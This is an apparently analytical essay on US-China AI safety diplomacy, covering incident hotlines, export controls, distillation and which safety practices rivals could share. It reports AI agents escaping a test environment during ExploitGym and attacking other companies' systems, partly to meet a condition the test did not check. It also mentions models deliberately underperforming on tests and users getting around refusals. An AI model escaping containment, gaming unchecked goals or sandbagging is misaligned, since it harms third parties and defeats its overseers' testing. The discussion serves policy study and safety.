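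On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the two governments had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He also said the United States expected the two sides to share "best practices" on how to test advanced models before developers release them, and on how to make sure that people stay in charge. Both statements come from Reuters' account of his prepared remarks, carried in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

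The testing exchange would be the most substantial item of the year because it concerns methods as well as aims. But Bessent said only that he expected the exchange, whereas he said the two sides had agreed on the channel, and he was speaking for one government. The term "best practices" is also vague. It could mean a procedure for running an uplift study, or only a set of principles that are already public.

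### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). His description of the agreement varied. He first said that humans should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

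If a drone loses contact with its operator, picks a target and fires, it breaks a rule requiring human involvement in any military decision, but a rule covering only major operations might allow it. Even the strictest version doesn't specify what the human must do. An officer who approves a list of targets in the morning and one who can stop each strike are both involved, but the second has far more control.

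The Shenzhen understanding is broader than the Lima statement, since it covers more than nuclear weapons, but the evidence for it is weaker. Its wording is Bessent's own description, whereas both governments endorsed the Lima wording. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. It is at least plausible that Xi agreed to something of this kind, because he had said in Washington in September that AI development should always remain under human control.

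Some reports said that a second AI result came out of Shenzhen. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) presents the phrase in its title as an agreement, but attributes it to an interview that Trump gave to NBC. According to the article, Trump said that it was good to have at least minimum guardrails, and that the leaders had not discussed what this meant. On the same day, he said that he opposed strong regulation of AI. Since nobody has defined the guardrails, neither country can be shown to have broken them, so the phrase is better evidence of Trump's attitude than of a commitment. It is still a change from September, when he was reluctant to add any guardrails.

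The two countries kept competing around the time of the meeting. Three days before it, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. In the interview about human involvement, Bessent also said that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He insisted that the military agreement had nothing to do with competition. Trump and Xi are due to meet once more in 2026, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

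### Agreements without the two leading powers

Other governments have tried to move faster. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but the document sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

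Neither the United States nor China signed the Paris Call, nor did Google or Meta. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did, so some of the leading American developers have made a promise about outside testing that their own government has not. The Paris Call and Bessent's speech the following day both cover testing and incident alerts. Governments with very different relations to each other seem to find these the easiest subjects to start with, probably because a loosely worded promise on either commits them to little.

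On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026). His appeal does not bind any state. Independent oversight would go beyond anything the United States and China have announced together, since neither has agreed to let an outsider check its developers.

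### How the incident channel would work

The channel is the most concrete measure that both governments have accepted. One way to assess it is to imagine that an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and begins breaking into hospital networks in Guangzhou, and the company notices on a Saturday night. This scenario is plausible, since OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July.

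Someone must first decide whether the incident qualifies. American descriptions of the trigger have varied: incidents that "could threaten national security" in New York, "SI incidents" in the fact sheet, and "serious incidents" in Bessent's November speech. An attack on hospitals is serious, but officials could argue for hours over whether it threatens national security. Berkowitz wrote in September that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

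China's severity grades for AI incidents could be a starting point for a shared definition if the United States agreed on an equivalent. The two governments would also need a much shorter reporting deadline than California's 15 days, which is too long for an attack that spreads within hours.

The American government may not know about the escape yet, either. Manoj Harjani, a researcher at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the plan lacked private-sector involvement. This is a serious gap, because companies run the most capable models and will usually see an accident first, and governments can only use the line to share what companies have told them.

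The channel also depends on someone in Beijing answering. Bessent, a treasury secretary, and He, an economic policymaker, negotiated the arrangement, but they are not the obvious people to stop a cyberattack, and the announcements of the channel identify no office on either side. Sun Chenghao, a research fellow at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that designated contacts, a way of classifying incidents and emergency procedures would help both sides establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. Sun argued that the channel requires only an admission that both countries are vulnerable, not strategic trust.

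The usual comparison is with the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in June 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. The hotline carried text, not voice. The agreement specified the cable route, a backup radio circuit and the equipment at each end. It also made each government responsible for delivering incoming messages to its leader promptly.

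During the Middle East war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and President Johnson used the link to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying towards the ship only to investigate. Soviet commanders might otherwise have taken the aircraft for an attack on Egypt. The message was short, revealed nothing secret and arrived in time to prevent a mistake. A government might send a similar message to tell China that an AI agent attacking Chinese computers had escaped and was not acting on government orders.

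The 1963 agreement was also vague about when the link should be used, limiting it only to emergencies. The two governments added detail in 1971, in an agreement on reducing the risk of accidental nuclear war. Each promised to notify the other immediately if an unexplained incident might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of war, or if its warning systems showed certain alarming signals. The state whose weapon was involved also had to make every effort to make it harmless. So states can set up a channel with vague rules and make them more specific later, although in this case that took eight years.

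China's record on crisis communication is less encouraging. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. Washington said it was a mistake. US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts, and President Jiang Zemin did not speak to President Clinton for about a week, even though the two countries had set up a presidential hotline the year before. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, Beijing declined a call from the American defence secretary.

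Better equipment would not have helped in either case, because China regarded itself as the injured party and refused to talk as a protest. The Guangzhou attack would put it in the same position. In 1999, though, Washington could offer little except an explanation and an apology. An AI alert could give Chinese engineers details of how the agent was getting in and how to block it, so Beijing would lose something by not answering. It would probably also help if those engineers could receive the warning directly, without waiting for politicians to decide whether to take the call.

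Finally, the announcements leave open what happens after the call. They do not commit the American government to shut the agent down or explain how it works, or China to keep the information confidential. The two countries made similar promises in September 2015, when Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that each side should respond promptly to requests for help with malicious cyber activity and cooperate to reduce such activity coming from its territory. They also planned a hotline for disputes over those requests. Negotiators could adapt that text for AI agents fairly easily, though they would have to add accidents, which a victim may not recognise as accidents until told.

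### What the commitments would share

Diplomats have promised to talk about AI far more often than they have promised to hand anything over. The table sorts the main commitments into rules, methods, results and artefacts. It leaves out Trump's undefined guardrails and Guterres's appeal because neither is a commitment.

| Commitment | Who stands behind it | What it would share | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
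| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Both rivals and other states | A rule, in very general terms | No threshold or test |
| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | 16 companies | A rule with thresholds | Each company sets its own |
| Human control of nuclear use, 2024 | Both rivals | A rule | AI advice before the decision |
| US-China AI dialogue, September 2026 | Both rivals | Views only, so far | No required outcome |
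| Incident channel, September 2026 | Both rivals | Results | Trigger, contacts and follow-up |
| Exchange of testing practices, November 2026 | The United States, as an expectation | Methods | Which methods, and when |
| Humans in military decisions, November 2026 | Both rivals, on Bessent's account | A rule | Meaning of "major" and "involved" |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six other states and ten companies | A rule on testing; results through alerts | No deadlines or risk limits |

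Of the eight, only the incident channel, the exchange of testing practices and the Paris Call go beyond a rule. The channel is the only one of these three that both Washington and Beijing have explicitly agreed to. No published text obliges either to send a particular alert through it, and nobody has promised to share an artefact.

None of the texts that both governments have accepted deals specifically with biological weapons. The Bletchley Declaration comes closest, with its general concern about biotechnology, while the bilateral commitments cover human control and communication. The two governments probably agree on the aim, since their own documents overlap substantially on weapons misuse. The more likely obstacle is that a useful rule would need a shared threshold and test, which would reveal more than a rule without them.

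## What makes a safety practice too sensitive to share with a rival

A safety practice is too sensitive to share with a rival when a state expects to lose more by sharing it than it would gain from the rival becoming safer. For example, a government might refuse to give a rival its test of whether AI models can help with biological weapons, even though it wants the rival's models to pass such a test. Sensitivity therefore depends on who the rival is, how much the rival already knows, and whether the state would be sharing a rule, a method, a result or an artefact.

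Sharing a safety practice may strengthen the rival's AI. It also reveals something about the sharer's models, methods or weaknesses, whether or not the rival uses the practice. Suppose an American company tells a Chinese one how it catches models that deliberately underperform in tests. The Chinese company now knows that the American company worries about this behavior in its own models, and roughly how well it can detect it.

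### Four risks of cooperation

Bucknall and colleagues name four risks of cooperating with a rival state on AI safety research. One is that the work will "advance the global frontier of (potentially harmful) AI capabilities" as a side effect. This can happen when a change that makes a system safer also makes it better at its tasks or fit for more uses. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that developers use to make chatbots helpful and well behaved. They add that a state worried about this risk might have reason not to do the research even on its own.

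Cooperation can also help the rival more than it helps the sharer. A state that leads in AI may fear that joint work will let the rival "improve their capabilities relative to the leader's". This worry is separate from worry about advancing the frontier, because a technique that improves everyone's models equally would advance the frontier without changing the gap. Safety testing, for example, can involve sharing elicitation techniques, which testers use to draw out a model's best performance and so find out the worst it can do. One such technique, telling a model to "think step by step", raised scores on many tasks, and some developers now build it into their models' standing instructions. A tester who explains such techniques to a rival is also explaining how to get more out of the rival's models.

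Another risk is that cooperation "could expose sensitive information regarding nationally strategic technology", which need not be AI. To estimate how much damage AI-driven cyberattacks could do to a country's digital infrastructure, researchers need to know that infrastructure in detail. If they work with a rival, they may have to reveal the infrastructure's weak points.

Finally, cooperation may "present opportunities for motivated actors to cause harm". If two rivals jointly build a tool to check compliance with an agreement, one could hide a backdoor in the tool and use it to cheat while appearing to comply. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders for any flaws they find.

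Bucknall and colleagues identified these four risks by reasoning from basic game theory, published research and historical examples. They ran no experiments and did not count how often past cooperation had leaked anything. They don't claim that their list is complete, and they leave the specific benefits of cooperation to later work. None of the 22 authors lists a Chinese institution, so the list may miss the concerns Beijing would put first. It is a good checklist, but it can't be used to decide whether a small gain in a rival's capability matters more than a large gain in its safety.

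### Training on human feedback

A practice is dual-use if people can use it both to make AI safer and to make it more capable or more harmful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is probably the best-known case. People repeatedly pick the better of two answers from a model. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the original model to give answers that the second model scores highly.

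In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano, showed that people could teach an AI system a goal that is hard to write as a formula by comparing examples of its behavior. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip after about 900 of these comparisons. The researchers were interested in safety because a system with a badly specified goal can do harm while scoring well.

Five years later, OpenAI applied the method to its language model GPT-3, which wrote fluently but often ignored what the user had asked for. People who rated the answers preferred a version with 1.3 billion weights, trained on feedback, to the original with 175 billion. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way and launched it in November 2022, so a piece of alignment research (work on making AI do what people intend) became part of a very successful product. Developers also use the method to teach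 models to refuse dangerous requests, though Bucknall and colleagues note that users can still get around the refusals.

A government could not have shared this method's safety benefits while withholding its commercial benefits, since both come from the same training. It would also have struggled to predict the commercial benefits. In 2017 the most striking result was a backflip, and a cautious official would probably have seen no reason to keep the method from China. No government had to make that decision, because the researchers published their work.

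Judgements about sensitivity can therefore go out of date quickly. Microsoft founded a research laboratory in China in 1998, when few people regarded AI as a strategic technology. In 2015 a team there introduced residual networks, which nobody could have listed in 1998 as something to protect. The design made it practical to train much deeper neural networks, and Bucknall and colleagues credit it with greatly advancing the field.

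### Weighing the gain against the loss

To decide whether to share a technique, a state has to compare the benefit of a safer rival with the costs. The formula below is an illustration with made-up numbers and comes from no published source, but it helps to show which estimates the decision depends on:

net gain = (1 − q)(Δp·L − Δc·K) − E

- q is the chance that the rival gets the technique anyway, for example by inventing it.
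- Δp is the fall in the chance that the rival's AI causes a catastrophe.
- L is what that catastrophe would cost the sharer.
- Δc is the rival's gain in capability, as a fraction.
- K is what it would cost the sharer if the rival became twice as capable, so a 2 percent gain costs 0.02 × K.
- E is the exposure cost.

Δp·L is the expected damage that the sharer avoids, and Δc·K is the harm to the sharer from facing a stronger rival. The formula multiplies both by 1 − q because sharing changes them only if the rival would otherwise have gone without the technique. The sharer incurs E either way, because the rival learns something about the sharer even if it would have found the technique by itself.

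Suppose that L = 1000, Δp = 0.02, K = 500, Δc = 0.02 and E = 3. The technique then reduces the sharer's expected damage by 20, but the rival's added capability harms the sharer by 10, a difference of 10. If q = 0.5, only half of that difference counts, and subtracting 3 for exposure leaves 2, so the sharer should go ahead. The table shows how the answer changes with the estimates.

| Case | q | Δp | Δc | E | Net gain |
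|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 3 | +2 |
| Rival will probably get the technique anyway | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 3 | −1 |
| Same, but sharing exposes nothing | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | +2 |
| Technique adds twice as much capability | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 3 | −3 |
| Rival is half as likely to use it for safety | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 3 | −3 |

When a rival will probably have a practice soon anyway (a high q), sharing it changes little for better or worse. If sharing also exposes information about the sharer, the harm from that exposure can outweigh the small benefit. With the numbers in the starting case, sharing stops being worthwhile once q passes 0.7. For a technique that mostly adds capability, a high q reduces the harm from sharing but cannot turn it into a gain.

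The value of q also depends on timing. A rival that would find a technique on its own in a year is still safer during that year if it gets the technique now. This matters between the United States and China, whose best models are only months apart. If the danger is already present, a few months of extra protection could be most of the benefit, and q should be low even though the rival would catch up soon.

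In the last row, the rival adopts the part of a technique that makes its models stronger and often ignores the part that makes them safer. Some techniques don't allow this. Training on human feedback provides both benefits together, but a developer can use an elicitation technique to improve its product without ever running the safety test that the technique came from.

The formula has no term for sabotage, the last of the four risks, because a state can describe a technique without giving the rival access to any of its systems. A formula for joint work would need to include that risk. This formula also leaves out anything useful the rival may share in return.

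The largest problem is that nobody knows L or K precisely. Two officials with the same intelligence reports could reasonably differ on K by a factor of ten, and in the starting case sharing is a mistake if K is above 700. Trump's remark that "whoever wins with AI wins" implies a very large K. Someone who fears an engineered pandemic more than Chinese leadership in AI would choose a very large L and share much more.

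### The 25-to-2 example

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) suggests deciding whether to share a technique by weighing how much safer it makes a model against how much more capable. In his hypothetical example, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable.

The ratio doesn't settle the question, because the two percentages measure different things. The value of a 25 percent improvement depends on how dangerous the rival's AI was before. If it had an 8 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the technique would lower that to 6 percent, which is the Δp of 0.02 in the starting case, and the net gain would be +2. If the chance was only 1 percent, the same technique would lower it by a quarter of a percentage point, and the net gain would be −6.75. With these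 numbers, sharing produces a net gain only if the initial risk is above 6.4 percent.

So a government that thinks catastrophe is unlikely has less reason to share, even when a technique looks overwhelmingly like a safety measure. But the value of sharing also depends on how bad the catastrophe would be. If L were 10,000 instead of 1,000, sharing would be worth +4.5 even with an initial risk of 1 percent. Sheehan's judgement is therefore most convincing for the gravest harms, such as a pandemic or a loss of control over AI, and much less convincing for moderate ones.

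One objection is that a safer model may be used more. Bucknall and colleagues raise this objection, noting that developers can use advances in safety to make a system more suitable for deployment. Suppose a technique cuts the risk from each use of a model by 25 percent. Running the model a third more often would return the total risk to its original level, and running it twice as often would raise the total risk 50 percent above that level.

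How much this matters depends on whether safety problems were delaying the model's release. They often don't seem to delay ordinary Chinese products. Very few models in the SemiAnalysis count had a published safety result by launch, which suggests that companies rarely wait for one. So a better safeguard against helping terrorists would probably not bring such a product to market much sooner.

Military systems are different because commanders have good reason to reject a targeting system that makes unpredictable mistakes, and a technique that made it reliable could lead them to deploy it. The gain in safety would then also be a gain in capability, and the sharer should count it in Δc. The objection is therefore stronger for techniques that make AI reliable in general than for those that only stop it from doing particular harmful things.

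Sheehan would most like the two countries to share ways of testing for dangerous new abilities, such as discovering novel pathogens or evading human control. But he recognises that in some areas, working out how to test for an ability can be hard to separate from working out how to build it. If detailed exchanges are too risky, he suggests discussing broader approaches to testing.

He also points out that the formula omits a benefit of technical conversations, which often reveal whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk. American officials can't simply believe China when it says it is testing for something, but they can ask how and learn a good deal from a vague answer. This information is valuable even if neither side adopts anything.

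### American export controls

Governments decide what is sensitive mainly through export controls. The main American rules for dual-use items are the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. These rules cover information as well as goods. If someone in California gives controlled technology to a Chinese citizen in the same building, the law may treat this as an export to China.

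The regulations exclude what is already public. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay from June 2026, describes the exclusion as covering widely disseminated software and connects it with the constitutional protection of free speech. The exclusion also covers published research, so an American scientist can post a new safety test online, where any laboratory in China can read it. Before sending the same test privately to a Chinese colleague, however, she may have to check the colleague against sanctions lists and the test against the list of controlled items.

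The law is most permissive about publication and makes confidential exchanges harder. But a confidential exchange is the better way to warn a rival about a dangerous weakness, because publication also reaches criminals.

American law has no settled rule for exporting model weights. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have created an export control category for them. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, reports that the Commerce Department has formally repealed it. This seems to leave no general licence requirement for weights, although the department can still impose one on a single company by letter.

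On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its Mythos and Fable models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence before the company exported the models or gave any foreign person access to them, including its own employees. Anthropic shut off access for all users. The company said officials were concerned about reported ways around the models' safeguards, but it considered them minor and common to other models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that the Commerce Department withdrew the requirement on 30 June after a review with the company.

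According to Anthropic, a reported weakness in a safeguard was enough to put two models under export control for 18 days. A company that finds a weakness in its own model now has a commercial reason to keep quiet about it, even to its own government, and that silence would weaken the incident channel with China.

The episode also raised the question of whether a company exports anything when a foreign user types a prompt and gets an answer. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described the order as an unprecedented use of export law, because it targeted the mere use of a model. The Harvard Law Review essay questions whether use counts as export. The user never sees the weights or the code, and BIS has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The Commerce Department withdrew the order, so it no longer had to defend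 treating use as export for these models.

Washington also treats computing power as sensitive. Under the rule announced just before the Shenzhen meeting, advanced chips need a licence if they are for a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A joint safety project in which a Chinese company rented American chips abroad could need such a licence. BIS's announcement (2026) says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. Bessent heads the Treasury, so the people negotiating AI safety with China also helped tighten the controls.

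### The distillation dispute

The best argument for treating access to a model as an export is that a rival can train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation, without seeing the weights. The Harvard Law Review essay replies that engineers can, with much effort, reconstruct some of a program's source code from the finished program, yet the law does not treat showing someone the finished program as exporting the code.

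The American agencies that accused six Chinese companies in September took distillation much more seriously. Their advisory named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, among others, and described distillation on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (September 2026). Distillation is not in itself illegal, and many developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict.

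Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the Americans in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026). An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington regards distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both claims are hard to check from outside, and each side has an interest in its own version.

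The dispute over distillation makes joint testing harder, because testers and distillers both collect a model's answers. They differ mostly in how many they collect. A test with a few thousand questions gives away little, since distillation usually needs far more answers, and the two sides could agree on a limit. But a government that has just accused Chinese companies of theft would find it politically difficult to let Chinese testers question an American model at all.

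Distillation also changes what is worth keeping secret. An ability that shows in a model's answers tends to leak to anyone who can use the model, so its q is high. The answers reveal much less about how the developer tested the model or what examples it used to train a filter. A rival is less likely to learn these details without help, so sharing them would make more difference, whether good or bad.

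The side whose models are distilled has a further reason to care about its rival's safeguards. A developer that copies a model's skill at biology does not necessarily copy the model's refusals, let alone a separate filter that ran on the original developer's servers. If American officials are right about how much Chinese companies have distilled, some dangerous abilities in Chinese models may have come from American models and have weaker safeguards. That would raise Δp and strengthen the case for sharing safeguards with the companies accused of taking those abilities.

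### China's draft list

China's commerce and science ministries published their own draft list on 16 October 2026. It would add 40 technologies, including 23 AI technologies, to the country's export control catalogue, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Public comments closed on 15 November. Exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day the draft appeared.

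The draft would ban some exports and restrict others. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (Rong 荣, 2026), an article from a Chinese news magazine, describes the criteria. The bans would cover large models trained on the country's most sensitive category of data, high-performance agents built for defence or critical infrastructure, and AI that generates and mutates malicious code. The restrictions would cover the core technology of any large model that used at least 10²⁶ operations in training, has at least 2 trillion parameters (weights), or ranks among the ten most capable models in the world. An agent could also be restricted if it can reliably break a task into 20 or more steps, or coordinate 60 or more agents at once.

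A model can sometimes reveal parts of its training data, so foreign testers with deep access to a Chinese model might extract information about China that has nothing to do with AI. This could be a large part of what Beijing risks by allowing such access. The four risks that Bucknall and colleagues list do not include this concern, at least not in this form.

Like the American regulations, the draft exempts technology that is already public. It also exempts ordinary use of Chinese models through apps, websites and programming interfaces. Rong applies these rules to Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, which all have more than 2 trillion parameters. The open versions of Kimi and Qwen are exempt because anyone can already download them, but ERNIE 5.0 is not, because Baidu has kept it closed.

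Exempting open weights is the wrong way round if the aim is to restrict the more dangerous models, since anyone can remove the safeguards from open weights. The exemption makes more sense if the aim is to restrict only what a control can still contain, because q is 1 for published weights and no licence requirement can get them back. But it also gives developers a reason to publish models they might otherwise have kept closed.

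The commerce ministry presents the controls partly as a safety measure. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes the ministry's aim of preventing misuse and "ensuring that AI remains under human control". A ban on exporting AI that writes malware fits this aim well, but other items have more to do with keeping valuable technology in China. Rong connects the draft with Manus, an AI agent company that moved from China to Singapore and then agreed to sell itself to the American company Meta for at least $2 billion. China blocked the sale in April 2026. Chinese analysts quoted in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (Global Times, 2026) also talk about keeping core technologies from leaving the country, but insist that exporters can still trade restricted items if they comply with the rules.

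The restricted items include AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities, which matters directly for safety cooperation. It helps defenders find and repair flaws, but attackers can use it to find and exploit them. Under the draft, a Chinese laboratory would need permission to share its technique with an American one. Telling an American company about a particular flaw in its product is different, because that shares a result rather than the technique. Chinese rules from 2021 already allow researchers to report an undisclosed flaw to the foreign company that makes the product, but not to other foreign organisations.

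The criteria both countries have used measure what a technology can do, by counting operations, parameters or agents. None measures how much safer the recipient would become, so they account for the risks of sharing but not the main benefit. A licensing official could consider that benefit case by case, but someone would have to make the argument, and the most likely applicant is a company that wants to make a sale.

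## Which safety practices could be shared

An official deciding whether to approve an exchange with a rival needs an assessment of each practice. The closest published equivalent is a set of ratings by Bucknall and colleagues, who compared four areas of AI safety research on the four risks of cooperation: advancing the frontier, helping the rival more, exposing secrets and giving someone an opportunity to do harm.

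| Research area | Advances the frontier | Helps the rival more | Exposes secrets | Opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

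Protocols, meaning written procedures and best practices, are the most suitable for sharing because they mostly record what everyone already knows. The main danger is that states and companies use standards bodies to favour their own industries. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telecoms standards that Chinese actors largely pushed through an international body and can now enforce on foreign companies in China. They regard such misuse as the exception.

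Infrastructure is the least suitable for sharing because it includes computing clusters, and a cluster that runs safety experiments can also train a harmful model. Testing software is safer to share if it only runs tests and comes without dangerous test questions. One example is Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute, which an international network of safety institutes has already used in a joint trial.

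None of the 16 ratings is worse than moderate, but this is only limited reassurance because people had already proposed or begun cooperation in all four areas. The four areas exclude alignment training and interpretability, which may do the most to help a rival build better models. They are also very broad. Evaluations, for example, include tests of whether a model makes up facts and tests of whether it can help design a pathogen, and no government would treat them alike.

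### Risk thresholds and safety frameworks

A developer writing a frontier safety framework chooses which harms to cover and where to set a threshold for each. This takes judgement but little secret knowledge, and many companies publish their frameworks, so a Chinese developer can download several American ones to use as templates. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models and reviews developers' safety claims, updated its catalogue of the frameworks' common elements in December 2025, according to METR's *Updates*.

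A country loses almost nothing by sharing a template, but sharing it doesn't achieve much either. The benefit comes when China and the United States use the same threshold, because a warning that a model has crossed it then means the same thing in both countries.

A shared threshold should not be so precise that it reveals dangerous knowledge. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (Knight and Singer, 2026) proposes that the two countries exchange information on testing and safeguards but withhold the exact biological or chemical knowledge that makes a model unsafe. A threshold that listed the laboratory steps a model must not explain would reveal which steps are hard. The two governments could instead define the threshold by an outcome, such as a model doubling the share of novices who complete a harmless stand-in task.

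Even a developer and a reviewer with access to its internal data can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that covered the dangers of AI doing AI research. METR reviewed that part with access to a private version of the report and other internal data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Rival governments would have even more room to disagree, so they would need to agree on both where to set a threshold and how to measure whether a model has crossed it.

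News that a particular model has crossed a threshold is more sensitive than the threshold itself. A rival can test a model that is already on sale and find this out for itself, but news about an unreleased model reveals how far ahead the sharer is.

Gene editing offers some hope that countries can align their rules without sharing technology. In 2018, He Jiankui, a researcher in China, caused an international outcry by revealing that he had secretly altered the genes of twin babies. Knight and Singer report that China then outlawed unauthorised editing of genes that pass to later generations and set up a national ethics committee. Many of its rules now match those of Europe and North America, at least on paper, and this did not require anyone to teach China better gene editing.

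China has several years' experience of registering and testing models by law, and Sheehan thinks American officials could learn from that system without copying the censorship it supports.

### Evaluations

Knowing how to test well for dangerous abilities makes a rival safer, because a dangerous model can pass a badly designed test. Knight and Singer mainly propose sharing how to run safety tests while withholding the tests' content.

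Rival states could discuss how to organise a red team, when other language models can replace human experts, and how to probe agents that write code or browse the internet. They would not share the specific tactics that make a model misbehave or give up sensitive data, because these could help a rival develop its own AI.

Biology is the most detailed example. A wet-lab proxy study is an uplift study in which people with different levels of experience do practical work in a controlled laboratory. The United States and China could exchange information on laboratory security and on harmless experiments that can replace dangerous ones. They would not discuss how experts get the model to help.

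The separation is imperfect because a good stand-in has to be difficult in the same places as the dangerous experiment. An expert who learns why the evaluators chose it therefore learns something about where the difficulty lies. The two sides could probably discuss the criteria for a stand-in, or use ones already in the scientific literature, but not explain each choice.

Basic advice would also add little, because Chinese laboratories already run such tests. Knight and Singer report that the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab evaluated 18 language models in July 2025 and found biological and chemical risks in most of them. It would be more useful for people who have run their own studies to compare what went wrong.

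Testers can be more open about hacking, because a test can use software flaws that are already public. ExploitGym, a test that academics published in May 2026, asks models to turn 898 real flaws into working attacks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave feedback and helped run it. The two best models succeeded on 157 and 120 tasks, according to Willison (2026) in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*. A Chinese developer can use the published test to find out whether its model needs stronger safeguards, but can also use the score as a target while training a better attacker. Bucknall and colleagues see this danger in any numerical test of a harmful ability.

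OpenAI's use of the same test produced a lesson that seems well worth sharing with a rival. In July 2026, its agents broke out of their test environment while working on ExploitGym and attacked other companies' systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the test included 198 tasks that none of the company's models had solved before the incident. Those tasks made up 93 percent of the ones the agents discussed with one another during the incident. Some agents had also read the test's public paper and code, and kept going to satisfy a condition that OpenAI's version of the test didn't check.

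A tester in Shanghai who knows this can check for impossible tasks beforehand, give agents an acceptable way to stop, and isolate the agents more thoroughly. The advice makes testing safer without showing anyone how to build a stronger model. It also fits Knight and Singer's proposal, because it concerns how to run a test and not what the test contains.

MacCarthy and Schonander cite Knight and Singer with approval and also put testing protocols and red-teaming at the centre of the exchange. But they would have each side share the "approaches and tools" it has developed, without a comparable list of tactics to withhold. That list makes Knight and Singer's version more useful to an official. MacCarthy and Schonander are stricter about access, but their decision to keep Chinese access to the latest American models off the agenda leaves little room for joint tests of those models.

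### Test results and the METR redactions

A test result can be more sensitive than the method that produced it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and kept the right to redact anything that was not public, but METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions. It found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase.

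Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This worry is reasonable here, because an account of how AI speeds up AI research may also show others how to speed it up.

METR had negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still have to trust METR, but they know roughly what is missing. In its review of a different Anthropic report, on the risk of models sabotaging the company's work, METR (2025) found the redactions justified on balance and accurately marked.

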